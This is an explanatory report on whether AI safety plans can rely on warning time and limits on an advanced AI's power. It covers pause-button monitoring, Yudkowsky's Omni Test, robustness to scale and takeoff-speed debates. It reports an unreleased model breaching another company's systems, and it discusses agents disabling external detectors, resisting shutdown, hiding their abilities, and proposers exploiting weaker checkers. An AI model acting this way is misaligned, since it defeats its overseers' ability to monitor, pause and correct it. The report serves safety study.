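# Can We Be Sure of Having Time to React to an Advanced AI, or That Its Power Is Limited?

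## How safety plans rely on warning time and limited power

A common plan for keeping an advanced AI system safe is for its developer to monitor it for unexpected gains in ability and be ready to pause it when one appears. The plan assumes that people will respond in time and that the system cannot do irreparable harm before they do. Both assumptions may well be true of a given system, but AI safety researchers have argued for at least ten years about how confident anyone can be of them in advance.

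This report concerns *advanced agents*, which are AI systems that pursue goals in the real world and are capable enough that their mistakes or bad aims could do great harm. A *capability gain* is an increase in what such a system can do. It can come from training, new tools, better use of an existing model, or the system's efforts to improve itself.

*Omnipotence test for AI safety*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), uses the pause button to show how easily a design can rest on an unnoticed assumption about speed. Programmers who watch for sudden gains in the AI's capability and then press pause are safe only if no gain comes too fast for them to react, which the design does not ensure. Yudkowsky preferred a system that would detect such a gain itself and stop until someone approved it. This fits his broader proposal, the Omni Test, that a design should stay safe or fail safely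 even if the AI suddenly knew everything and could do anything.

AI companies now run versions of the pause-button plan, and OpenAI has published figures for its own. Automated detectors monitor its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause button is a central system that tracks research workloads and, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

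Google's plan works over a longer period. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would test its models often enough to "have notice" before they reached a dangerous level of capability. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "alert thresholds" below those levels and calls the gap a "safety buffer". If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too thin, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. The framework also relies on limited power. It treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the listed levels as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

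Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also provided for a pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

### The condition for safety

*Warning time* is the time between a capability gain and the first serious harm it makes possible. *Response time* is the time people need to notice the gain, decide what to do and carry it out. The pause-button plan works only if

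time to notice + time to decide + time to act < warning time.

OpenAI's targets add up to about an hour on the left-hand side. Any harm a model could do within that hour would come before the pause. The hour starts only when the monitoring detects something. Before OpenAI expanded the system in 2026, it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, and in an unmonitored run, noticing a problem could take any length of time.

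Chemical engineers have worked with the same inequality for years. They use the term "process safety time" for the interval between an alarm and the accident it is meant to prevent. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

(danger level − alarm level) ÷ rate of change.

In one of Akintoye and Harrow's cases, a compressor has an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, the operator would have ten minutes after the alarm to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. Industry guidance recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a unit of a petrochemical plant, and the available time fell well short of that in all three. They concluded that an alarm that relies on a human response would not work as a safety layer there, however diligent the operator.

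Their calculation is possible because the engineers know the compressor's rated limit and can simulate how fast it heats up. Google's safety buffer has the same form, a distance divided by a speed, but nobody has established the level of ability at which a model could do irreparable harm, and the speed of progress can change between one test and the next. Warning time also starts at the gain itself, rather than at an alarm as process safety time does, so any delay in noticing the gain leaves less time to react. Akintoye and Harrow cite the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a failed sensor kept the alarm from sounding, a backup switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

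The second assumption concerns *maximum power*, which is the most an agent could bring about in the world with the knowledge, tools and access it has or could obtain. What an agent could obtain matters because it may exceed what the agent was given. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a list of the permissions that OpenAI had granted the model would have understated its power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the incident as one reason for OpenAI's changes to its safety practices.

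An agent's power affects both sides of the inequality. Developers who expect weeks of warning usually do so because they think the agent lacks the means to do serious damage sooner, so their estimate of time depends partly on their estimate of its power. An agent that can hide its activity also takes longer to notice, and one that can copy itself elsewhere may make the pause useless. A firm limit on power would make warning time much less important. If the agent could do nothing irreparable, a late response would mean damage and expense, but people could then repair the damage and fix the system.

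An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure alone would make the safety plan fail. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on a method first developed for the US military, distinguishes load-bearing assumptions from vulnerable ones, which later events could easily overturn. In his example of a dinner for two, the other person's availability is load-bearing because the plan collapses if they cannot come. Their availability is also quite vulnerable on a first date, but probably solid for a spouse's birthday. Dewar was most worried about load-bearing assumptions that nobody had written down. In 1987 he and his colleagues found one in proposed American military doctrine, which depended on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons. The planners then changed the doctrine to address it openly. In a pause-button plan with no firm limit on the AI's power, sufficient warning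 time is a load-bearing assumption that also often goes unstated.

### Estimates and bounds

To be sure that the inequality holds, a developer needs an *upper bound* on response time, which is a value that response time is certain, or nearly certain, not to exceed. The developer also needs a *lower bound* on warning time, which is a value that warning time is certain, or nearly certain, not to fall below. If the plan also relies on limited power, it needs an upper bound on maximum power.

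Yudkowsky doubts that people can be extremely confident when they "lower-bound the reaction times or upper-bound the power" of a very capable agent. It is ambiguous whose reaction times he means. Grammatically they are the agent's, and a lower bound on them makes sense if it means the least time in which the agent could turn a new capability into harm, which is a lower bound on warning time. They could also be those of the programmers, whom he discusses shortly afterwards, but a lower bound on how long programmers take would be no use, since the danger is that they take too long.

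A bound is much harder to get than a good estimate. Suppose that a response takes 2 days with probability 0.9 and 10 days with probability 0.1. Warning time is 30 days with probability 0.95, 5 days with probability 0.04 and 1 day with probability 0.01. The average response then takes 2.8 days and the average warning time is 28.7 days, so people seem to have ten times as long as they need. If the two quantities are independent, the possible combinations are these:

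| | Response takes 2 days | Response takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time is 30 days | in time (85.5%) | in time (9.5%) |
| Warning time is 5 days | in time (3.6%) | too late (0.4%) |
| Warning time is 1 day | too late (0.9%) | too late (0.1%) |

The plan fails 1.4% of the time, mostly in the one-day case. That case adds only a hundredth of a day to the average warning time, so someone who looked only at averages could leave it out without noticing a difference.

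The same numbers also give bounds on response time and warning time. With at least 90% confidence, the response takes no more than 2 days and the warning time is no less than 30 days, which leaves a comfortable margin. With 99% confidence, the response takes no more than 10 days and the warning time is no less than 5 days, so the bounds no longer guarantee a response in time. Faster responses would help up to a point. If every response took 2 days, the failure rate would drop from 1.4% to 1%, and it would stay there until responses took less than one day. Even then, the plan would be safe only because the example has no warning time shorter than a day, which someone would have to show in a real case.

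Assuming that warning time and response time are independent is optimistic too. A fast-moving crisis may also confuse people, or the agent may be concealing what it does, and either could slow the response. If every short warning were followed by a ten-day response, the failure rate would be 5%.

### How much confidence is enough

Whether a 1.4% chance of failure is acceptable depends on how much harm the failure would do. If a company would tolerate that chance of losing a week's work, a harm a thousand times as bad would carry the same expected loss only at a probability of about 1 in 71,000. Irreparable harm calls for more caution than this calculation suggests, because nobody can correct the plan afterwards. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Developers also rely on the plan again with every capability gain. If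 each gain carried an independent 1.4% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over fifty gains would be about a half.

According to *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the typical assumption for a well-designed system is that an operator has a one in ten chance of failing to take the correct action when it is needed. Some companies credit an operator's response to an alarm with cutting the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* then classes the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a more demanding standard. These figures are for plants that engineers understand well. A person with a pause button might do better than one in ten, but a plan that needs 1 in 71,000 would have to get most of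 its safety from other measures.

Engineers usually handle uncertainty about time by keeping a margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses a rule of thumb that automatic shutdown systems should respond in less than half the time available. He finds the rule somewhat arbitrary and calculates that it allows for a system slowing by about 7% a year for ten years, as valves stick and sensors foul. Judged by its average times, the example above easily satisfies the rule, but it still fails 1.4% of the time. A margin protects against the kind of change its designer planned for, which here is a gradual slowing of the equipment. With AI, the larger worry is that warning time will shrink, possibly all at once.

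A system is not necessarily dangerous just because nobody can establish a limit. In the example, the plan works 98.6% of the time, yet the developer cannot give bounds that both hold with 99% confidence and guarantee success. Tests of real models can also leave the risk uncertain. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) says it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not think those tests make a strong case that the risk is high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An inconclusive result is evidence of danger only to the extent that dangerous systems produce it more often than harmless ones.

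A developer can still act on the doubt. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing some work because of this uncertainty.

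### Four views of what to do

People who agree that warning time and limited power are both uncertain still disagree about how to build and govern AI. Yudkowsky and those who share his view would rely on neither, and would design the agent to stay harmless or stop itself however fast its abilities grew. Others expect progress to be gradual enough to measure and would keep a safety margin, because slow improvement, as the textbook chapter *Takeoff* argues, gives people time to find and fix problems before systems become much more powerful. A third group counts on physical processes, institutions and other people, which may limit what even a very capable agent can do and how quickly. A fourth group thinks developers should slow down or stop until they understand the limits better. OpenAI took a small, temporary step of this kind in August 2026, when it paused some of its frontier training and,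 according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), moved resources to safety.

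## The view that safety should rest on neither assumption

Yudkowsky set out the Omni Test in a short wiki article last edited on 1 April 2016. He argues that if an AI's code would lead to disaster once the AI had unlimited knowledge and power, the programmers should write different code, because they have built something that would hurt them if it weren't too ignorant and weak to do so.

The test applies to agents meant to act in the real world, where the range of possible actions is very wide. An agent passes if it stays aligned, meaning that it still pursues what its makers intended, or if it stops to ask a user. If developers predict that the agent would act destructively, Yudkowsky wants them to treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have so much power.

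### The reasoning behind the test

Suppose an agent does no harm today, but its designers predict that it would do catastrophic harm if it had unlimited power. The design is the same in both cases, so the agent must be harmless today because of something it does not know or cannot do, and the designers are relying on that limit to last. To be sure of staying safe, they need a bound on the agent's maximum power or on warning time, but Yudkowsky thinks "epistemic obstacles", or limits on what people can know, make it hard to be extremely confident in either. Since the designers choose the code, he thinks they should remove the need for a bound instead of trying to prove one.

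He does not list the obstacles in that article, but related texts supply two. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from the website for which Yudkowsky wrote the Omni Test, an engineer has to find one design under which a bridge stands, while a cryptographer has to find a design that survives every attack an opponent could think of. A cipher that has survived all attacks so far may still fall to the next. An upper bound on an agent's power is similarly hard to establish, because it must hold for every strategy the agent might find, while people can check only the strategies they think of. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* mentions an AI on an isolated computer that produces phone signals by varying its memory use. It adds that even this strategy is not really unexpected, since a human wrote it down.

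A good record in ordinary use is also weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue about computer security, describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understood the program might find one in an afternoon. An agent looking for a way around a restriction is in the attacker's position, so years without an incident would be little evidence of what happens once it starts looking.

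Both obstacles make a bound hard to establish. Yudkowsky also has a reason not to rely on a bound even if it were proved. He thinks that if a design is predicted to fail when the AI has unlimited power, the design already has a more general flaw.

### The rocket and the planets

Yudkowsky gives the example of a rocket. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's code and make its engines explode. He says the engineers would conclude that the program had a major bug, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. Correct code would not blow up the rocket under any alignment, so the program must be mishandling some general case, and something more common might trigger the same fault.

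Astronomers can predict alignments centuries ahead, so "not for a hundred years" would be about as firm a bound as engineers ever get. If engineers should fix the code even with that bound, they have more reason to fix a design that depends on a guess about what an AI will be able to do.

In practice, NASA has been less strict. The programmers who wrote the space shuttle's operating system in the 1970s did not expect it to be in orbit on New Year's Eve, so on 1 January its main computers would count on to day 366 while other systems went back to day 1. Nextgov's *Shuttle's clock could mean bad time for space program* (2006) reported that NASA had always had enough time to avoid flying over the holidays. A spokesman said the flaw was "not a safety of flight issue", and Boeing's spokesman said that every software change required costly recertification.

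By then NASA was hurrying to finish the International Space Station before the shuttle retired, and avoiding the date had become inconvenient. Moses (2007), in *Year-End Roll-Over (YERO)*, compared the options for the shuttle's managers. Software that handled the new year automatically would have required changes to timing functions that every flight used, and Moses rated this option high in both cost and risk. He recommended a small software change and a manual reset taking less than 20 minutes. The shuttle would still have to avoid crossing the new year during launch, re-entry and some other phases of flight.

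For years, then, NASA relied on not expecting the situation to arise. It could do so safely because it chose its own launch dates and knew exactly when the year would end. The developer of an advanced agent has no such control over what the agent will discover or when. But the shuttle example counts against the idea that a known bug always deserves a general fix, since Moses thought the general fix would endanger flights that had nothing to do with New Year.

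The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because of an assumption of the kind Yudkowsky warns about. On 4 June 1996, it veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), its guidance units ran software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error when the software converted them to whole numbers. They protected only four, to limit the load on the computer, and reasoned that the other three were "physically limited" or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about one of the three, and nobody had checked their reasoning against the path Ariane 5 would fly. The part of the software that failed was not needed on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

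How far this carries over to AI depends on why an agent would fail under unlimited power. If it would do harm because its aims are bad, those aims are the same at every level of power, and the extreme scenario reveals a defect it already has. Another agent might have acceptable aims, as far as anyone can tell, and fail only when it has options that no one has considered. That defect might never matter in practice. Yudkowsky's answer is that this second agent should recognise that something strange has happened and stop.

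### Stopping without waiting for people

This is why Yudkowsky prefers a system that pauses itself until somebody agrees it should continue, rather than one that runs until programmers press a pause button. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes a system that measures its own improvement and suspends itself after a set amount. He had once suggested something like this for an AI left running overnight, and the other person replied that such a fast gain seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that designers should not have to guess the speed, because if the system works as intended, its makers are safe even when the gain takes a millisecond.

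The programmers can then take a week to respond, even if the warning time is shorter, because the agent does not use its new ability in the meantime. The design has its own assumptions, mainly that the system can recognise a gain in ability and will stop before using it. But developers can test and change the design, whereas they can only estimate how fast an AI might improve. Building such a check is a separate engineering problem, as is keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, which Yudkowsky also favours.

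Stopping also has to be safe. On Ariane 5, the software detected its error and shut down the guidance unit, as the specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. The Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", since the rocket could not recalculate its orientation in flight. An agent that paused while running a power grid could cause similar trouble, unless its designers had arranged for someone or something to take over.

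A detector attached to the agent from outside would fail the Omni Test, because an all-powerful agent that wanted to keep going could disable it. To pass, the agent must not try to get around the pause. Yudkowsky's test therefore leads to a broader rule about what the agent looks for.

### No search for ways to do harm

Arbital calls this rule the non-adversarial principle. Under it, developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and then try to make sure that it fails. For example, if they try to keep an AI off the Internet merely by disconnecting its computers, the AI may still search for a connection. They are then betting that it will not find one, even though it could find strategies they never imagined. The principle treats such a search as a design fault even if it finds nothing, so the developers' first task is to build an AI that would not use the Internet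 even if it had access.

This is hard because harmful searches can arise inside useful ones. An agent cannot fetch coffee if someone has shut it down, so a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee will also cover ways to avoid shutdown. If programmers make the agent want to have an off-switch, it will still prefer that nobody presses the switch. If they make it want people to be able to press the switch whenever they wish, it has a reason to influence what people wish. Arbital describes implementing the principle as a major open problem.

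This is the weakest point in the case for the Omni Test. "Why not write different code?" is a fair question only if somebody knows what that code would be. Developers also do not write the behaviour of current AI models line by line. They train the models, and training a model towards one goal can produce a system that pursues another. Yudkowsky accepts that the problem is unsolved. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he did not expect even a significant chance that anyone would survive.

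### The order of defences

Yudkowsky does not object to barriers, and he calls estimating an agent's actual capabilities "a reasonable project". But he wants designers to start by assuming that every barrier will fail, and to design an agent that stays harmless or fails safely whatever it learns to do. They should then assume that this design has failed and add barriers, such as a Faraday cage to block radio signals. These should prevent a total catastrophe as long as the agent has only realistic power and cannot break the known laws of physics. The strength of the barriers can depend on estimates of the agent's power, because the plan does not need the barriers to work.

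Arbital compares this with the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. The shell is there in case the core melts down, but operators don't plan to let the core melt because the shell will contain it. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* applies the same idea to the Omni Test, in which designers should assume that the AI will get Internet access "on some random Tuesday". An AI is safe if it would use the access well, or if it would leave the connection alone because its programmers had not approved it. The second kind does not need perfect values, so the test is easier to pass than the word "omnipotence" suggests.

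Computer security offers an example. A website has to check passwords, and someone may steal the file that stores them. The owner could hide the file, or encrypt it and hide the key, but both measures work only if the thief doesn't find the hidden file or key. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* recommends storing only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compare with what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though the owner should still protect it in case somebody breaks the hash.

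Adding barriers does not give the same security, because they can fail together. Suppose each of seven barriers stops nine attacks in ten. If they failed independently, only one attack in ten million would get past all seven. But if one attack in a hundred uses a route that avoids all of them, at least one in a hundred succeeds, and adding more barriers to the guarded route would not stop those attacks.

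Others think several imperfect layers are the best anyone will get. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem. He expects safety to come from "defense in depth" and a lot of work on safety infrastructure before and after companies deploy their systems. Yudkowsky also wants several layers, but he thinks one of them should be enough by itself. Nobody currently has such a layer for advanced agents, so Barak's approach is closer to what developers can do now. Its success depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons, and the hardest case would be a highly capable agent looking for a weakness they share.

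### Robustness to scale

The Omni Test looks only at the extreme of power. The alignment researcher Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, considered what happens when an AI's capability changes in either direction, or changes in only one part of the system. He distinguished three properties:

- *Robustness to scaling up* means that safety does not depend on the system being too weak to do something. Garrabrant's example of a failure is an AI with restrictions that make the best way of reaching its goal also produce a side effect its designers like. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions.
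- *Robustness to scaling down* means that safety does not depend on the system being powerful enough. Suppose an AI predicts what people would think of its actions and takes only those they would approve of. With perfect predictions it does only what people would accept. With worse ones the errors can multiply, and the AI may end up pursuing a goal that looks random.
- *Robustness to relative scale* means that safety does not depend on the parts of a system being about equally capable. One part might suggest plans while another looks for problems in them. If the suggesting part becomes much stronger, it may find plans that exploit the weaknesses of the checking part.

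The Omni Test can miss dangers that appear when an AI is scaled down. An AI that predicts people's approval might be perfectly safe if it knew everything, but dangerous at the level of ability its makers could actually achieve. A designer who checked only the case of unlimited power would judge it safe, so the Omni Test has to be used alongside checks at realistic levels of ability.

In a comment on the Omni Test, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote that he did not expect large gaps in power between the parts of a system to go unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that the design should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or stop, much as it would after a sudden gain. *The Sweet Lesson*, by Jesse Hoogland (2025), proposed that safety methods should improve as developers give them more computing power. For example, a longer debate between AI assistants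 would make people more confident that the training was encouraging honesty. If it works, such a method gets stronger as the AI does, but it has to keep pace with the AI, so relative scale matters here too.

Garrabrant cared about this because he thought AI was early on its growth curve, where large differences in capability could appear quickly. He expected scaled-up versions of today's designs to exist one day.

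### Finding assumptions and approving releases

One objection is that no real system will ever be omnipotent, so the test demands something that nobody can achieve or needs. Yudkowsky's modest requirements partly answer this. He grants that it may be impossible for any design to use unlimited power safely, but a design that noticed it had gained such power and suspended itself would still pass. He also asks developers only for a "reasonable expectation" of safety, not a proof.

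Extreme assumptions can be useful even when they are false. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by Buck Shlegeris (2021), gives the example of cryptographers who assume a spy reads every message. They know this is usually untrue, but a method that works against such a spy also works in every easier case. If they find no such method, they learn that they must keep the spy out in some other way.

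Shlegeris warns against confusing this with a prediction. When an agent is looking for a way past its controls, we can't dismiss a harmful action as far-fetched, because the agent is selecting for such actions. Training, however, is not aimed at producing a harmful agent, so it matters how common harmful agents are among those it could produce, and the mere possibility of one proves little. Someone who uses the Omni Test to show that an agent is dangerous must therefore give some reason to think it has harmful aims.

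It takes little effort to use the test to find hidden assumptions. Developers go through their safety plan and ask what would happen if each limit on the agent disappeared. They can then redesign the system, or write the assumption down and look for evidence. This could have helped with Ariane 5. The Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the decision from outside reviewers. The Board said that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, which would have shown that the guidance unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory.

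The test is far more demanding as a condition for release. No experiment can make an agent omnipotent, so a developer would have to use an understanding of the agent's aims to argue that it is safe. Google's framework would fail because, under it, the risk from some models is acceptable because they are expected to lack the ability to do severe harm. If regulators imposed the condition today, they would probably have to block every advanced agent.

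Arbital's *AI safety mindset* accepts that such a strict standard would be a poor use of resources for an ordinary word processor. It defends the standard for space probes and reactor controls, where people can't wait for a failure before fixing the fault, and even more strongly for advanced agents. A critic replied in a comment on the article that researchers have to choose which failures to work on. The critic argued that a safety method that made AI a hundred times as expensive to run would very likely fail too, however well it handled exotic cases, and preferred to look for workable methods first and become stricter once people understood the options.

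Garrabrant also allowed that developers may have to depend on systems that are not very robust to scale. He wanted developers to realise when they were relying on such systems, and to "be careful not to push them too far". To do that, they need to know what such a system can do and how quickly its abilities are changing.

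## The view that progress is gradual enough to measure and answer

Christiano thinks people will probably be able to see dangerous abilities coming. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build. The worse system would still be useful enough to change the world a great deal, so few transformative inventions should arrive without a noticeable forerunner.

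The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of progress matters for safety. If AI improves gradually, the danger will become obvious before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and there is time to involve governments. If AI improves in one leap, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, and nobody will have tried them on anything comparable.

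Some people have even concluded that building advanced AI soon would be safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from limited to overwhelming abilities, is worth more than time before it, and that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts early. (AGI is AI with general abilities like a human's.)

### Gradual progress can still be fast

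Christiano made his view testable by stating it in terms of world output. He predicted that output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be a far greater upheaval than anyone alive has seen. He claims that a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, which leaves only a few years between the first clear signs and the most extreme growth.

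Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and in a later discussion he put the more extreme version that Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10–20%. A fast takeoff need not end in disaster, but by Christiano's estimate, a plan that works only if takeoff is slow relies on an assumption that has about a one in three chance of being false.

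Even if he is right, the four years may not feel like four years of warning. In the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, one participant found it hard to picture AI showing up in economic figures well before it became superintelligent. Another replied with a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 1, the model gives these figures:

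| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so Christiano's prediction more or less comes true. But someone watching only the economy would see nothing unusual in year 1. If they waited for growth of 20% before acting, they would have one year left before the year in which output doubles.

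AI output, however, triples every year from the start, so someone who measured AI itself would have seen the trend much earlier. This supports Christiano's general view but counts against using world output as the measure. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested that forecasting platforms or the share prices of companies such as Google might give earlier signs, because forecasters and investors try to anticipate what AI will do.

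Tom Davidson made the most detailed early estimate of how long takeoff might last, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how much time would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. To answer this, he estimated how much more "effective compute" the second kind of AI would need. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms.

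Davidson's answer was about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this pace to Mount Everest. Each point on the mountain is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it.

Davidson also gave rough probabilities, assuming AGI would arrive by 2100. He thought takeoff had about a 50% chance of taking less than three years, a 25% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of less than three months. Warning time could be even shorter, because an AI might become able to do serious harm well before it could do every job.

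He gave a 10% chance that the period would be shorter than three months, but when he measured the automation of AI research alone, from 20% to 100%, that threshold rose to a year. He expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so people tracking AI research would get an earlier warning. These figures were one forecaster's judgment in 2023, and he described them as not robust, but they suggest that the choice of what to measure can add months of warning.

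### Whether there will be a forerunner, and whether people will see it

Yudkowsky doubts that progress will look smooth at the time, even if somebody later finds a measure on which it was. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. A rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200 transforms society within a year.

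He also thinks weaker systems may have little visible effect on the world. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, but a dangerous AI would not need their approval. An AI might also hide its abilities. If it had an IQ of 200 that doubled every six months, and needed 800 to defeat humanity, its best plan would be to appear harmless for a year.

Regulation affects what the public sees, but a developer can test a model long before regulators approve any product that uses it. Deception is a worse problem for Christiano's view, because it can defeat the developer's tests too. Deception requires an AI that already has bad aims and enough skill to hide them, so it matters whether tests can catch earlier, clumsier attempts.

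The two men also disagree about whether a weaker forerunner must exist. Yudkowsky's examples of technologies without one are the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' plane, which was the first that could fly rather than a bigger version of one that couldn't. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule, but thinks the specific reasons to expect a jump were much stronger in that case.

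They argued most about chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements went unused until they arose by chance. AI companies want useful systems, so they will make easy improvements as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution here to a company that forgot to have a sales department and sold millions of products as soon as it set one up.

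Yudkowsky agreed that the path should look somewhat different when people are training AI to be general, but he did not think this meant an almost-general system would come first and have a modest effect.

Christiano's answer is good evidence about abilities that companies train for and sell. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, many of which companies do not want. He wrote that the features of a technology nobody is trying to improve "change rapidly all the time". Hacking falls in between, since few companies set out to sell an AI that breaks into computers, but they all want one that is good at programming. A developer who relies on gradual progress therefore has to show that the dangerous ability itself rises gradually, because steady improvement in the product does not prove that it does.

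Christiano similarly expects AI to be only mediocre at improving itself for a while before any system becomes very good at it. Whether the mediocre stage would last long enough for people to respond depends on how fast AI research is speeding up.

### How large a difference is too large

Christiano took the same view when he and Yudkowsky discussed gaps in power between the parts of a system. He thought it would be nice if a system stayed safe even when one part became omniscient, but that this was "pretty ambitious". He expected that AI systems would by then be designing new ones, and that they would notice any large gap.

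He also anticipated the reply that if a design fails when the difference is large enough, nobody should trust the real difference to be small. He didn't find that compelling when people "can say relatively precisely what kind of differential is small enough". In the same way, an engineer who knows that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes needs to know how much the lorries weigh, but doesn't need the bridge to carry an infinite load.

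Yudkowsky's proposal that the system should check for such gaps narrows the dispute somewhat. If people can state the safe difference precisely, they can usually program a check for it, so the remaining disagreement is over whether to build the check when the dangerous case seems improbable. Another commenter pressed Christiano to name the mechanism that would keep an AI safe if one part did become much stronger than another. Another participant pointed out that Christiano had only called the situation unlikely and had not claimed it would be safe. A plan like his can therefore be quite reasonable, but it needs evidence about how unlikely the situation is.

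A commenter on Garrabrant's post about robustness to scale made a more modest assumption. He said that his own safety scheme probably required only that one more training update not make a model much better. Training consists of a great many updates, each a small adjustment to the numbers inside the model. If each step is tiny and the previous version of the model can check the next one, nobody has to predict how much the model will improve in a year.

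The difficulty comes with asymmetric games, in which the two sides do different jobs. In Garrabrant's example, one part proposes plans and another checks them. The same training might improve the proposer faster than the checker. If each update makes the proposer 0.02% better and the checker 0.01% better, then after 10,000 updates the proposer is 7.4 times as good as it was and the checker only 2.7 times, although neither ever made a noticeable jump. The person who raised the objection thought the assumption was either too weak to cover this case or, if strengthened to cover it, too strong to believe. The reply was that asymmetric games were indeed the interesting case.

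In a later comment on the post, the user adamShimi questioned whether relative scale was as fundamental as Garrabrant's other two properties, arguing that there is no general reason to expect the parts to differ much when developers train both in the same way. That may often be true. To check, a developer would have to measure each part separately on the job it does, and keep measuring as training continues.

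### Thresholds, tests and buffers

AI companies have written policies based on this view. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of these policies describe ability levels at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards, and the companies compare their test results with those levels.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to open new ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

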